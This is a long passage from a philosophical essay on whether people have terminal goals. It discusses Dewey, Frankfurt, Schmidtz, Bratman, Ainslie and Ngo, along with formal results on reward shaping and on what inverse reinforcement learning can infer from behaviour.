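For example, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance. A hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all. On Dewey's view, it would have been irrational for her to treat the lake's value as fixed before she knew what getting there would involve or what would happen when she arrived.

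The obvious objection is that she turned back because she didn't want to be hurt, and nothing at the ditch changed that want. Dewey conceded that judgement at some point "runs against the brute act of holding something dear as its limit". He added that she could examine her fear of injury later, perhaps after it had stopped her from reaching too many lakes. So he agrees with Hume that reasons stop somewhere each time a person deliberates, but denies that they must always stop in the same place. The walker may also want her original goal as much as ever, like the brother who withheld the penicillin. She would probably go on to the lake at once if the bear left and someone built a proper bridge.

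Dewey has a better example of deliberation changing what someone likes. A man usually buys cheap, durable suits and cares little about style. He now needs a suit for job interviews, and he expects to care more about style once he has the better-paid job. After thinking about it, he finds he likes a stylish suit more than he used to, and not only because it may impress an employer. Dewey concluded that whether style is instrumental or intrinsic depends on how the man regards it at the time, not on the nature of style. An advocate of the relational account would say much the same.

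Dewey illustrated the connection between means and ends with a comic essay by Charles Lamb, *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig*. In Dewey's retelling, a house burns down with pigs inside. The owners search the ruins, scorch their fingers on the meat, put their fingers in their mouths to cool them and discover the taste of roast pork. After that, whenever they want pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argued that if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, this would not be absurd, because the people get what they want. It becomes absurd only when one compares the cost of a house with that of other ways to roast a pig. He accepted that people enjoy the taste immediately, but thought this did not justify saying that its value is independent of everything else.

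However, a believer in terminal goals can explain the absurdity just as easily. The owners also want somewhere to live, and they are burning it down. If they cared only about pork and had an endless supply of houses, their method would merely be slow. Inventing the oven doesn't change how pork tastes, so learning about better means changes what the owners will give up for pork, not how much they like it. In other activities, the means are part of what people like. Schmidtz mentions builders of model ships, who want the finished ship to be beautiful but would see no point in building one that took a moment to assemble. Dewey's continuum describes these builders much better than it describes Lamb's pork eaters.

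In a passage McDonald quotes when discussing Dewey's theory of value, Dewey also recommends measuring how much a person values an end by the care she takes over the means, not by what she says about the end. The choir example measured priority in nearly the same way. But this measure can't distinguish an instrumental goal from a terminal one. A tenant and a miser may take equal care over getting money, although only the tenant would stop if rents fell to zero. The measure also fails when no means are available. A woman whose son is missing at sea may want his return more than anything, yet be unable to do anything to bring it about.

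### Beardsley's doubts about intrinsic value

Monroe Beardsley developed Dewey's theme in *Intrinsic Value* (1965), arguing that all value is extrinsic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that things can be useful only if they serve something good in itself. He therefore rejected the series of "why?" questions that ends in "it just is". He also argued that the concept of intrinsic value is inapplicable because, even if something had such value, nobody could know that it did, so the value could play no part in anyone's reasoning.

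A quick answer is that most things probably have both intrinsic and instrumental value, since whatever is good in itself also has effects. Beardsley would say that this misses the point, because he denies that anything has intrinsic value. A more direct answer is that things may have properties nobody can detect, so our ignorance wouldn't show that nothing has intrinsic value. Even if nothing did, the concept would make sense as long as something could. These answers defend the concept's coherence but not its usefulness, since someone deciding between two jobs gets no help from a kind of value she can't recognise.

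Beardsley's doubt is about value, but a similar doubt applies to motivation. Everything a person wants has further consequences, so it is unclear how anyone could establish that she wants something apart from all of them. The removal test can never take away every consequence, but it can make some explanations very unlikely. For example, if the miser keeps hoarding after he has lost interest in impressing the neighbours, it becomes harder to maintain that he wants money only for what it brings.

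### Ends that people adopt because having them is useful

Dewey thought caring about something for its own sake could be useful. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he says pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, as they might enjoy poetry. He argues that those who never do will later miss some of the ways arithmetic can serve their other ends.

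Harry Frankfurt applied a similar idea to life as a whole in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). He argued that people need things to care about for their own sakes, because otherwise they would have nothing worthwhile to do and would be bored. The usefulness of a final end lies in the activity it calls for, and doesn't depend only on how much good achieving it does. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagines someone who could produce a great benefit by pressing a button. He says a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller end that required complex and varied work. Frankfurt also thought that people can't work out what to care about unless they already care about some things, though these can change.

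Schmidtz's example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what she wants to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends. She chose surgery as a means of settling on a career, but that can't be why she pursues it now, because she has already settled on one. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. She no longer has the goal of settling on a career either, because she achieved it, but she continues to pursue surgery for its own sake.

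A critic could answer that Kate still values having a career and practises surgery for the sake of that. Schmidtz accepts that she may still value it. He compares the career to a parked car, which its owner always values but has to chase only if the brake fails. The distinction between valuing something and having to pursue it is fair, but it weakens the example as evidence, because a satisfied want hasn't been removed. A better test would be to offer Kate a swap, as with the enamelled frying pan, and see whether she refuses an equally prestigious and interesting career in law that needs no retraining.

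It may also seem odd that anyone could come to want something for its own sake because wanting it that way is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which an evil demon threatens you with severe suffering unless you value him for his own sake. You would have every reason to comply, but it is hard to see how thinking about the threat could make you value him that way. Schmidtz answers that people gradually acquire such ends through habit. Kate goes to lectures, learns to tie sutures and treats patients, and at some point she no longer needs to ask why she is doing it. Until then, the kind of commitment Michael Bratman describes in his work on plans may keep her going.

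Schmidtz also thinks people are more likely to become devoted to a pursuit that they are good at, that is difficult without being overwhelming, and that other people depend on them to do. Kate plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that she gets from medicine. These criteria may explain why the pianist came to care about playing but the van driver never came to care about driving, a question Ngo left open. Driving the same round every day may be too easy, although the driver's customers depend on him as much as anyone depends on a pianist. Schmidtz offers his criteria as rough guides for comparing ends and doesn't test whether they predict which ends people become attached to.

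Schmidtz then asks whether a person needs any ends that she must simply take as given. In his example, Kate starts with a biological wish to survive. Having things to live for strengthens that wish, so she has a reason to find some. Once she has found a career in surgery and a husband, she has a reason to survive, because she must be alive to pursue them. Each part of the circle now has a justification. Schmidtz compares the original wish to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind.

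Schmidtz distinguishes Kate's reasons for choosing surgery from her reasons for pursuing it, so this is not the kind of circle that premise 4 rules out. She chooses surgery because she is looking for something to live for, but when she pursues it, her reasons stop at surgery itself. The circle also needs a wish to start it, although Schmidtz says that a wish for happiness or a dislike of boredom would do as well as the wish to survive. He therefore shows how someone could justify all her ends, but not that she could derive all her wants from one another.

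Frankfurt and Schmidtz partly support the relational account. If they are right, people can acquire terminal goals while pursuing other goals, so terminal goals needn't be inborn or beyond the influence of other goals. But their explanation also depends on the distinction that Ngo wants to drop. Surgery gives Kate so much to live for because she no longer treats it as a way of getting something to live for. Without the difference between wanting surgery for itself and wanting it for that purpose, it would be hard to explain what she gained by becoming devoted to it. An advocate of the relational account could call this difference a gain in underived priority and allow that it comes in degrees. That would preserve Schmidtz's explanation, but the account would then have to give underived priority as large a role as power or replaceability.

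### People who cannot be replaced

Schmidtz's last example is the hardest for the relational account. Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, her devotion should end when it no longer serves that purpose. She should go back to looking for a husband as she did when she said there were lots of fish in the sea. But she can't, and not just any suitable man could fill the gap in her life.

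Many of Kate's goals, such as paying the mortgage and retiring to the coast together, depended on her husband, and on the relational account this is what made him hard to replace. But suppose replacing him would upset none of these goals. Another man, just as kind and funny, is willing to move in, pay half the mortgage and retire to the coast with her, and all her friends like him. Kate would hardly think this solved her problem, and her reason wouldn't be that changing husbands was too much trouble. She may marry the second man, be happy with him and still miss the first, whereas the driver in the chocolate example doesn't miss his keys once the pizza is on its way.

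One defence is that the difficulty of rearranging a life can explain an attachment without being the person's reason for it. Two sisters who grew up speaking Welsh don't speak it to each other to avoid the nuisance of changing to English, but the years they spent building a relationship in Welsh help to explain why English would feel wrong. Similarly, Kate's love may be strong because so much of her life grew up around it, even if she never thinks about that. This answers the objection that the difficulty isn't her reason, but it doesn't explain why she would refuse even if there were no difficulty.

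A better defence of the relational account begins from Schmidtz's remark that the compartments of a life take the shape of whatever fills them. When Kate was single she wanted a husband, and many men could have been one. After ten years of marriage, many of her wants are about this man. She wants to know how his quarrel with his brother will end, and to go back with him to the beach where they once got lost. Nobody else can satisfy these wants. If advocates of the account count them, as well as how hard it would be to rearrange the rest of her life, they can predict that Kate will refuse a substitute. They can also predict that people become harder to replace as others get to know them. And they can allow for Schmidtz's observation that the compartments are somewhat elastic, so Kate may in time want to find a husband again.

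Parents' attachment to newborn babies is a problem for this defence. If a hospital offered to exchange a couple's day-old daughter for an equally healthy baby, they would refuse. This is probably because they wanted their own child before they knew anything about her, and she is the only baby who fits that description. Their months of preparation don't explain the refusal, since the cot and the name would suit the other baby equally well. If so, she is irreplaceable because of a desire they had before they built much of their lives around her.

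To explain Kate's love for her husband in Ngo's way, one would have to show that it gets its priority from other things she wants. Showing that her love depends on their relationship would not be enough. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue in *A Distinction in Value* that a thing or a person can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to something else. If people's attachments work the same way, Kate can love her husband for his own sake because of the years they spent together. But those years are a relation between two people, and Ngo's proposal is about relations between goals.

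Her wish to hear about the quarrel and her wish to return to the beach don't seem to be the source of that priority. She has them largely because she loves her husband, and after his death neither can be satisfied with him. Habit may explain her grief in the first few weeks, when she lays two places at the table much as someone reaches for a light switch during a power cut. But a widow can lose all such habits, remarry, and still miss her first husband thirty years later. In the terms of the choir example, her love has underived priority that belongs to one man. The relational account can include that priority in its equations, but the difficulty of replacing him doesn't explain where the priority comes from.

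## How goals gain and lose control: plans, drives and bargaining

A goal can have a high priority but little control over what someone does, or the reverse. Kate may want her late husband back more than anything else, but she chooses when to get up and which bus to catch to suit an appointment with a solicitor, which she hardly cares about. If terminal status doesn't give goals their control, something else must. The main candidates are plans, drives, bargains between a person's present and future interests, and the merging of several goals into one. Each of these may also depend on terminal goals at a lower level, in which case the explanation would still need the category.

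### Plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans that organise a person's activities over time and with other people. In an example from *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would do, but he has arranged to see an old friend then, so he rules it out. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He chooses between them based on his desires, but his earlier intentions determined which options he considers.

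People also tend not to reconsider their intentions. Bratman imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. If he stopped to think, he might prefer the quartet. But thinking takes time, and changing one plan can upset others. Suppose the quartet would be worth 5 units more to him than the play, but reconsidering would lose him 8 units in time and disruption. Then it is reasonable for him to go to the play, even though he would have chosen the quartet if he had not already made a plan.

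People seldom work out whether to reconsider a plan. Bratman thinks that habits usually determine when they reopen a question, and that these habits are reasonable if they serve a person's desires well enough in the long run. Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that whatever prompts someone to reconsider has to take less effort than deliberation, or she might as well deliberate all the time. He writes about computer planners based on Bratman's theory, but one of his examples is a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. The traveller has bought her train tickets and booked a hotel when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess. Here the artist's name is enough to make the traveller reconsider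 without first comparing the two weekends in full, though she may still choose Broadway.

Bratman notes that people adjust their other plans to fit an intention, which makes the intention harder to abandon. Like the van driver's job, an intention can therefore control other goals even if all of its priority derives from other goals.

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle shows how far this power extends. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. Edward McClennen argues that you should form the intention and then drink, because people who follow this policy get the money. Bratman disagrees. He thinks you should reconsider a plan when you would obviously do better to drop it and have no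 reason to distrust your judgement.

His reason is that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, and plans get their authority by contributing to this. He also assumes that intrinsic desires are among a person's reasons for forming an intention. His theory therefore explains how a merely adopted aim can govern conduct, but it relies on terminal goals to explain why the aim should govern it.

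Bratman later looked for a further source of plans' authority. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he asks whether planners would still endorse the norms of planning after reflecting on them, and his more recent essays appeal to people's interest in governing their own lives. If everyone had that goal, it would give each of us a reason to stick to our plans even when no other desire did. Elijah Millgram, reviewing *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), doubts that the goal is so common. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many people long for uncontrollable passions and urgent events. People also give up some control when they have children, work for capricious employers or rearrange lunch at the last minute. A battalion commander has to plan as carefully as anyone, although others set his goals. These examples make self-government a poor candidate for the one terminal goal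 that gives all plans their authority, although people who give it up may still value it.

### Drives

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that the source of control lay in drives beneath a person's plans. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he writes that a philosopher's morality reveals how his innermost drives are ranked. In *Daybreak* (1881), he lists six ways to weaken a drive: avoiding occasions for it, restricting it to fixed times, indulging it to the point of disgust, linking it to a painful thought, putting one's energy into something else, or weakening the whole body. He adds that the person who struggles against a drive isn't a neutral judge, because a rival drive, such as a wish for rest or a fear of disgrace, makes him want to struggle.

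Paul Katsafanas gives an influential reading of this psychology in *The Nietzschean Self* (2016). He takes a drive to be a disposition that shapes what a person notices and finds attractive, and he distinguishes its aim, which is a characteristic kind of activity, from its object, which is whatever provides an occasion for that activity. For example, a man with a strong drive to fight might play competitive chess at school, become a barrister, and in retirement quarrel with his neighbour about a hedge. He would say that he cares about the hedge, but if the neighbour cut it down, he would soon find something else to quarrel about, because the hedge is only the current object of a drive that aims at fighting.

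If Katsafanas is right, the removal test gives different results for the man's interest in the hedge and his drive to fight. The interest is easy to replace, even if he believes he cares about the hedge for its own sake. The drive doesn't serve any of his other goals, so it has underived priority. The terminal category therefore returns at the level of drives, but it applies to an activity that the man may not know he is seeking. This kind of explanation is too easy to give, since one can invent a drive to fit any series of hobbies. Better evidence for the drive would be that the man became more quarrelsome in one part of his life when he was deprived of quarrels in another.

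Scholars disagree about what ranks one drive above another. The simplest view is that the stronger drive ranks higher. In *The Soul of Nietzsche's Beyond Good and Evil* (2012), Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick argue that rank is more like political authority. Suppose Kate is on call at the hospital and the phone rings at three in the morning. Her desire for sleep is far more intense than her concern for a patient she has never met, but she gets up. Someone who thinks rank is strength can reply that her concern must have been stronger, because it won. That explains nothing unless strength can be measured by something other than which desire won, such as how long each desire lasts or how much it would take to override it.

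The authority view has its own difficulty, because a drive that can recognise another's right to command begins to look like a small person inside the larger one, with goals that need explaining in turn. Katsafanas avoids this by treating drives as dispositions of the whole person. Bratman's theory suggests how such a person could still have an order of rank that doesn't match the intensity of her desires. Kate agreed weeks ago to be on call, and the intention she formed then rules out staying in bed, even if it isn't intense at three in the morning. This doesn't require her desire for sleep to understand an order.

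### Bargaining with one's future self

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains how goals gain and lose control by the way people value delayed rewards. He argues that a reward's present value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. The usual formula for present value is V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the reward's value when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures the person's impatience.

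Suppose Nora is going to a party where drinking would be worth 60 units to her. Staying sober would give her a clear head the next day, worth 100. Let k be 1 per day. A week before the party, the values are:

- drinking: 60/(1 + 7) = 7.5
- a clear head: 100/(1 + 8) = 11.1

She plans to stay sober. At the party, drinking is worth 60 and a clear head the next day is worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50, so she drinks. Her preference changes half a day before the party, when both are worth 40. If she discounted at a constant rate, say by half for each day of delay, drinking would always be worth a fifth more than a clear head, so her preference wouldn't change.

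Nora's preference for a clear head can regain control if she makes a personal rule. Suppose she faces the same choice every evening and believes that if she drinks tonight, she will drink on later evenings too. She can then compare two series of rewards by adding up the present values in each.

| Evenings covered by the rule | Value of drinking every time | Value of staying sober every time |
|---|---|---|
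| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 110 | 108.3 |
| 4 | 125 | 128.3 |
| 7 | 155.6 | 171.8 |

Once the rule covers four evenings, she prefers to stay sober even with a drink in front of her. Neither reward has changed, and nobody has to enforce the rule. But she would do even better by drinking tonight and staying sober on the other three evenings, which is worth 138.3. The rule therefore fails if she can convince herself that tonight is an exception. Ainslie thinks this is why people prefer clear rules, such as never drinking, to rules like drinking in moderation. He compares this to repeated bargaining between a person's successive selves, each of whom cooperates only if she expects the later ones to.

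At first, the rule's priority depends on Nora's other goals. Suppose she wants a clear head only because she has exams, and without them it would be worth 55. Without exams, drinking would be worth more however many evenings she considered together, so she would have no reason to keep the rule. But Ainslie warns that rules can become compulsive. Someone who believes that one lapse will destroy her self-control may obey a rule long after it has stopped doing her any good. To an observer, keeping the rule would look like a terminal goal, although she may be protecting her confidence in all her other rules.

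In Ainslie's model, interests compete for reward, so the model needs something that a person finds rewarding. But A can stand for any kind of reward, including money that someone wants only to pay the rent, so we can't tell from the formula which rewards are terminal. Ainslie also argues that people can produce some emotional rewards for themselves, but that these become less rewarding unless they depend on surprising events outside the person's control. A football supporter lets his happiness depend on results he can't influence. He could have chosen another team at six, but switching whenever his team lost would spoil the game for him. His devotion is then partly a way of getting excitement, although it works only if he doesn't treat the team as replaceable.

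### Goals that absorb other goals

A goal can also lose control by becoming a special case of a broader one. In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes how people come to see their earlier values as examples of simpler, more general values. A child's desire to win games may become a desire for large-scale achievement, and several separate worries about damage to nature may become a commitment to environmentalism. Ngo thinks people trade off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, the preservation of the values they already have. Utilitarians favour simplicity, so someone who valued honesty for its own sake may, after becoming a utilitarian, treat it only as a means, as the man whose job rewarded lying did.

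Ngo also describes the reverse process, in which a broad value becomes narrower. People may begin by caring about relationships in general and end up caring mainly about particular ones. Kate's marriage fits, since she began by wanting a husband and came to want the particular man she married.

One commenter asked why anyone would replace her values in this way. If she cares about three things, she has no reason to start caring about a fourth that sums them up. She might use it as a shortcut, but she would keep checking it against the original three. For example, someone who loves only Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everyone in it. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to preserve. A person with two moral rules may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, and a broader value can help her decide.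 Another commenter thought this person could learn which rule wins in which situation, as chess experts learn exceptions, so her values would become more detailed instead of simpler.

The first commenter suggested that people adopt broad values because they forget that these were shortcuts. Reminding them should test this explanation. If the man who works on the economy has merely forgotten about Alice and Bob, the reminder should make him willing to drop any project that doesn't help them. If Ngo is right, he may remember them and still prefer the broader value. Ngo acknowledges that the theory is very speculative, and no one has shown that either explanation is the usual one.

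In the same post, Ngo defines values as terminal and strategies as instrumental, with goals in the fuzzy area between them, but he doubts that motives divide cleanly. By 2026 he wanted to do without the terminal kind. Yet his example of honesty depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental motives. The new utilitarian starts lying because honesty no longer has priority of its own and now gets all its support from the goal of increasing welfare. The commenter also argued that a desire for systematic values would itself have to be a very strong value to overcome the others. Ngo answered that capable minds tend to correct thoughts that don't make sense. If so, the pressure towards simplicity may come from how people think and need not be another terminal goal.

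### Coalitions

In *Coalitional agency*, a post online by August 2024, Ngo treats the conflict between old and new values as a negotiation. He assumes that goals act like agents with an interest in their own survival, and that they bargain with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. In his example, a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven learns that there are no souls. If the goal could never change, he would have to base his actions on far-fetched possibilities in which God exists after all. He could instead drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps to avoiding torture while he is alive.

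This explains how a childhood goal might still have some influence on an adult whose other goals are much more sophisticated. The goal gained its influence early, and an adult can often satisfy a child's wishes with little effort. But nothing obvious stops the adult from breaking the agreement. Ngo suggests that she might keep it because, if she ignores her past self, her future selves may ignore her. This is close to Ainslie's account of personal rules and has the same weakness, since she can always decide that this promise is an exception.

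Ngo admits that treating a broad worldview as an agent is more plausible than treating a minor desire as one. The model also assumes that each party pursues its own interests. It can explain how terminal goals share control, but not how a mind could do without them.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a mathematical theory of such coalitions. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, on the assumption that an agent favours what it predicts. An outcome's value to the agent, which they call its welfare, is the logarithm of that probability. To combine several agents, they use a rule called logarithmic pooling:

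P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first agent assigns to outcome o, and β₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. An agent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

For example, suppose a man has a quiet side and a lively side with equal weights. Both sides' first choice is dinner with friends, but the quiet side's second choice is reading and the lively side's is dancing. The numbers below follow a construction from one of Lee and colleagues' proofs.

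| | Dinner | Reading | Dancing | Expected welfare of the quiet side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet side alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Lively side alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.79 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |
| Simple average | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |

The quiet side does better in the logarithmic pool than alone, and by symmetry so does the lively side. Both do worse under a simple average. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability always lies between the members' own probabilities. If one member gives dinner a 60 per cent chance and the other 90 per cent, both would prefer dinner to be more likely, so any figure in between helps the first and harms the second.

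They also prove that some sets of agents can't all benefit, whatever their weights, and that an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a woman might gain from taking a demanding job although the part of her that wants sleep does not.

However, a man who loves reading might not agree that his quiet side had benefited. In the example, that side's welfare rises because dinner, which it already favoured, becomes nearly certain, but the chance of reading falls from one evening in ten to about one in ninety.

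Another theorem covers the case where one part gains weight but the agent's overall behaviour hardly changes. If no part with similar tendencies has lost weight, some opposing part must have gained weight too. Lee and colleagues apply this to language models, but the algebra is general. If a man's generous side gains influence and he gives no more than before, something else must have changed to cancel it out. The theorem doesn't predict that suppressing a desire will strengthen it, and experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

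The result that bears most directly on terminal goals comes from Lee and colleagues, who prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of different subagents, in endless ways. Take a woman who spends 50 per cent of her free evenings painting, 30 per cent swimming and 20 per cent at the cinema. She could consist of two equally weighted subagents, one indifferent between the three activities and one that favours them at about 66, 24 and 11 per cent. She could equally consist of a subagent that loves the cinema and a second one calculated to keep her overall choices the same.

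Each subagent can be divided again in the same way, so the model has no lowest level at which to look for terminal goals. At every level, each subagent has its own welfare function, which doesn't depend on what the others want. In that sense every subagent has terminal goals, but only by definition. Lee and colleagues say that the parts in their theory need not correspond to identifiable parts of a real system. To show that some part of a person has terminal goals, one would first need independent evidence that the part exists.

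## Formal models: when behaviour can and cannot reveal terminal goals

Lee and colleagues proved that the way a woman spends her free evenings doesn't show which subagents she consists of. It may not show what she wants for its own sake either, even if an observer treats her as a single agent. Several sets of wants can produce the same behaviour, and an end in one set may be only a means in another. Computer scientists and economists have worked out how far this problem extends and which observations reduce it.

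### Moving a reward without changing behaviour

Programmers often give a learning program extra rewards for progress, which they call shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed guiding animals to complex behaviour through simple tasks. The learner may, however, pursue the extra rewards and neglect the task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this, though Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975.

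In their model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each step may bring a reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Now give every state s any number at all, called its potential and written Φ(s). For each step from a state s to a state s′, add this amount to the reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that the best course of action stays the same whatever the potentials are.

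Suppose a woman is at home without money. She can work for a day, get paid, and then buy a meal worth 10 to her. Nothing else brings her any reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once she has money, the value of her situation is 10. At home it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the meal is one step further away. After the meal it is 0.

We can compare this woman, the eater, with two others, the fidget and the earner, whose rewards come from hers by shaping. The fidget's potential in each state equals the state's value, which is 9 at home, 10 with money and 0 after the meal. The earner's potential is 10 with money and 0 in the other two states.

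| Step | Eater | Fidget | Earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a day and get paid | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Buy the meal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at home for a day | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Keep the money for a day | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The fidget's reward for the meal, for instance, is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0, and her reward for a day at home is 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. She gets nothing from the meal but is uncomfortable whenever she puts things off. The earner likes being paid, gets nothing from the meal and dislikes having unspent money. Yet all three women go to work and then buy the meal.

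Each woman gains a state's potential when she arrives there and loses it when she leaves. After discounting, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the state she started in, which she loses whatever she does. For the eater, working is worth 9 and staying at home for ever is worth 0. For the fidget, working is worth 0 and staying at home for ever is worth −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9. Working is therefore worth 9 more than staying at home for each of them, as it is for the earner. So shaping can move a reward from an end to a means, but it can't remove the difference between working and staying at home, which some reward must still account for.

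Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, one must assume that any other change to the rewards could alter the best behaviour, unless it only rescales them all or adds a constant to them. Unlike an earner, for example, a miser likes having money and doesn't mind keeping it, so he has no reason to buy the meal. An observer can tell him from the other three by watching what he does on payday.

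Shaping also makes it harder to distinguish between wanting a thing and expecting something from it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that receives none but starts with correspondingly higher estimates of the reward its actions will lead to. The two revise their estimates in the same way throughout, and under a broad class of decision rules they behave indistinguishably. A boy who enjoys each bit of progress at the piano could therefore practise in the same way as a boy who expects from the beginning that practice will bring good results.

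### What one environment leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given way of behaving is best. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of their motives was to model how humans and animals learn.

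The test compares the agent's usual action in each state with taking a different action once and then returning to its usual behaviour. A set of rewards fits the behaviour if no such departure would have given the agent more total reward. Many sets pass, including one in which every state is equally rewarding, because an agent with no preference between states has no reason to act differently.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this uncertainty from the rest. Doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each, changes only the units. But behaviour in a single environment may also be consistent with different wants. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a place x, and some of these paths pass through another place, y. The agent may want only x, or it may also like y a little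 and go that way when the route is no longer. If x is a meal and y is money, watching the agent in the same maze for longer won't show whether it wants money for its own sake.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much remains unknown. They studied agents that usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one, with costly mistakes less common than cheap ones. How often such an agent chooses each action reveals how strongly it prefers one to another. Even so, an observer can assign any value v to each state and find rewards that fit:

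reward = λ × log(frequency of the action) + v(present state) − γ × expected v(next state)

Here λ measures how erratic the agent is. With three states and two actions in each, there are six rewards to find, but the observer learns only three independent frequencies, because the two frequencies in each state add up to 1. The values of the three states therefore remain free. Anyone looking for terminal goals needs to separate what a state yields immediately from what it leads to, and behaviour in one environment doesn't do this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that better statistics wouldn't help and that economists who estimate preferences from choices have the same difficulty.

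Some wants do not affect behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes rewards for impossible steps among the things that can change without affecting behaviour. Kate's wish to have her late husband back is one such want, so an observer who saw only her actions could set its reward at any level.

### What more environments add

The obvious remedy is to change the environment. In Amin and Singh's maze, the experimenter can move the walls so that the agent has to make a detour to reach y. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can settle in only one of the two places, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, as much as x.

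They also describe an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. She first asks the agent to choose between staying in one state for ever and staying in another. By testing many pairs at once, she can halve the list of candidates for the best state each round, so finding the best of 64 states takes six rounds, and finding the worst takes another six. She then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. About seven more rounds determine every reward to within 1 per cent of the range between best and worst.

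The choice between two permanent states is a removal test. Someone who wants money only for the rent would not care whether they were locked up for ever with a suitcase full of banknotes or an empty one, while a miser would want the full one. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that experimenters have this much control. They ran simulations in which an experimenter could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter used a single layout, even the most accurate method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

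Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough for the slightly erratic agents they studied. Two different discount rates can also be enough. Suppose an observer knows that a woman is either the eater or the earner, with the rewards in the table. When γ is 0.9, working is worth 9 more than staying at home in either case. When γ is 0.5, it is still worth 9 more to the earner, who enjoys being paid straight away, but only 0.5 × 10 = 5 more to the eater, who has to wait for her meal. If the woman goes to work less reliably when she is impatient, she is probably the eater.

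People may supply some of this evidence without an experimenter, because their impatience varies with the delay. At the party in the earlier example, Nora valued a clear head the next day at 50 and a drink at 60. If the 50 came immediately instead, perhaps as pride in refusing, she would still drink. But a week before the party, she would value that reward at 50/(1 + 7) = 6.25, less than the 7.5 for drinking, so she would no longer plan to stay sober. Her plans, unlike her choice at the party, would thus show whether the reward for staying sober comes that evening or the next morning.

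The two environments must differ in a way that rules out alternative rewards. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the rewards remain ambiguous if one set of potentials in the first environment and another in the second turn them into the same alternative rewards. An observer would learn nothing new about the woman's rewards by watching her in a second town where work leads to money and money to meals in the same way. If the towns differ only slightly, small errors in estimating how often she makes each choice can produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

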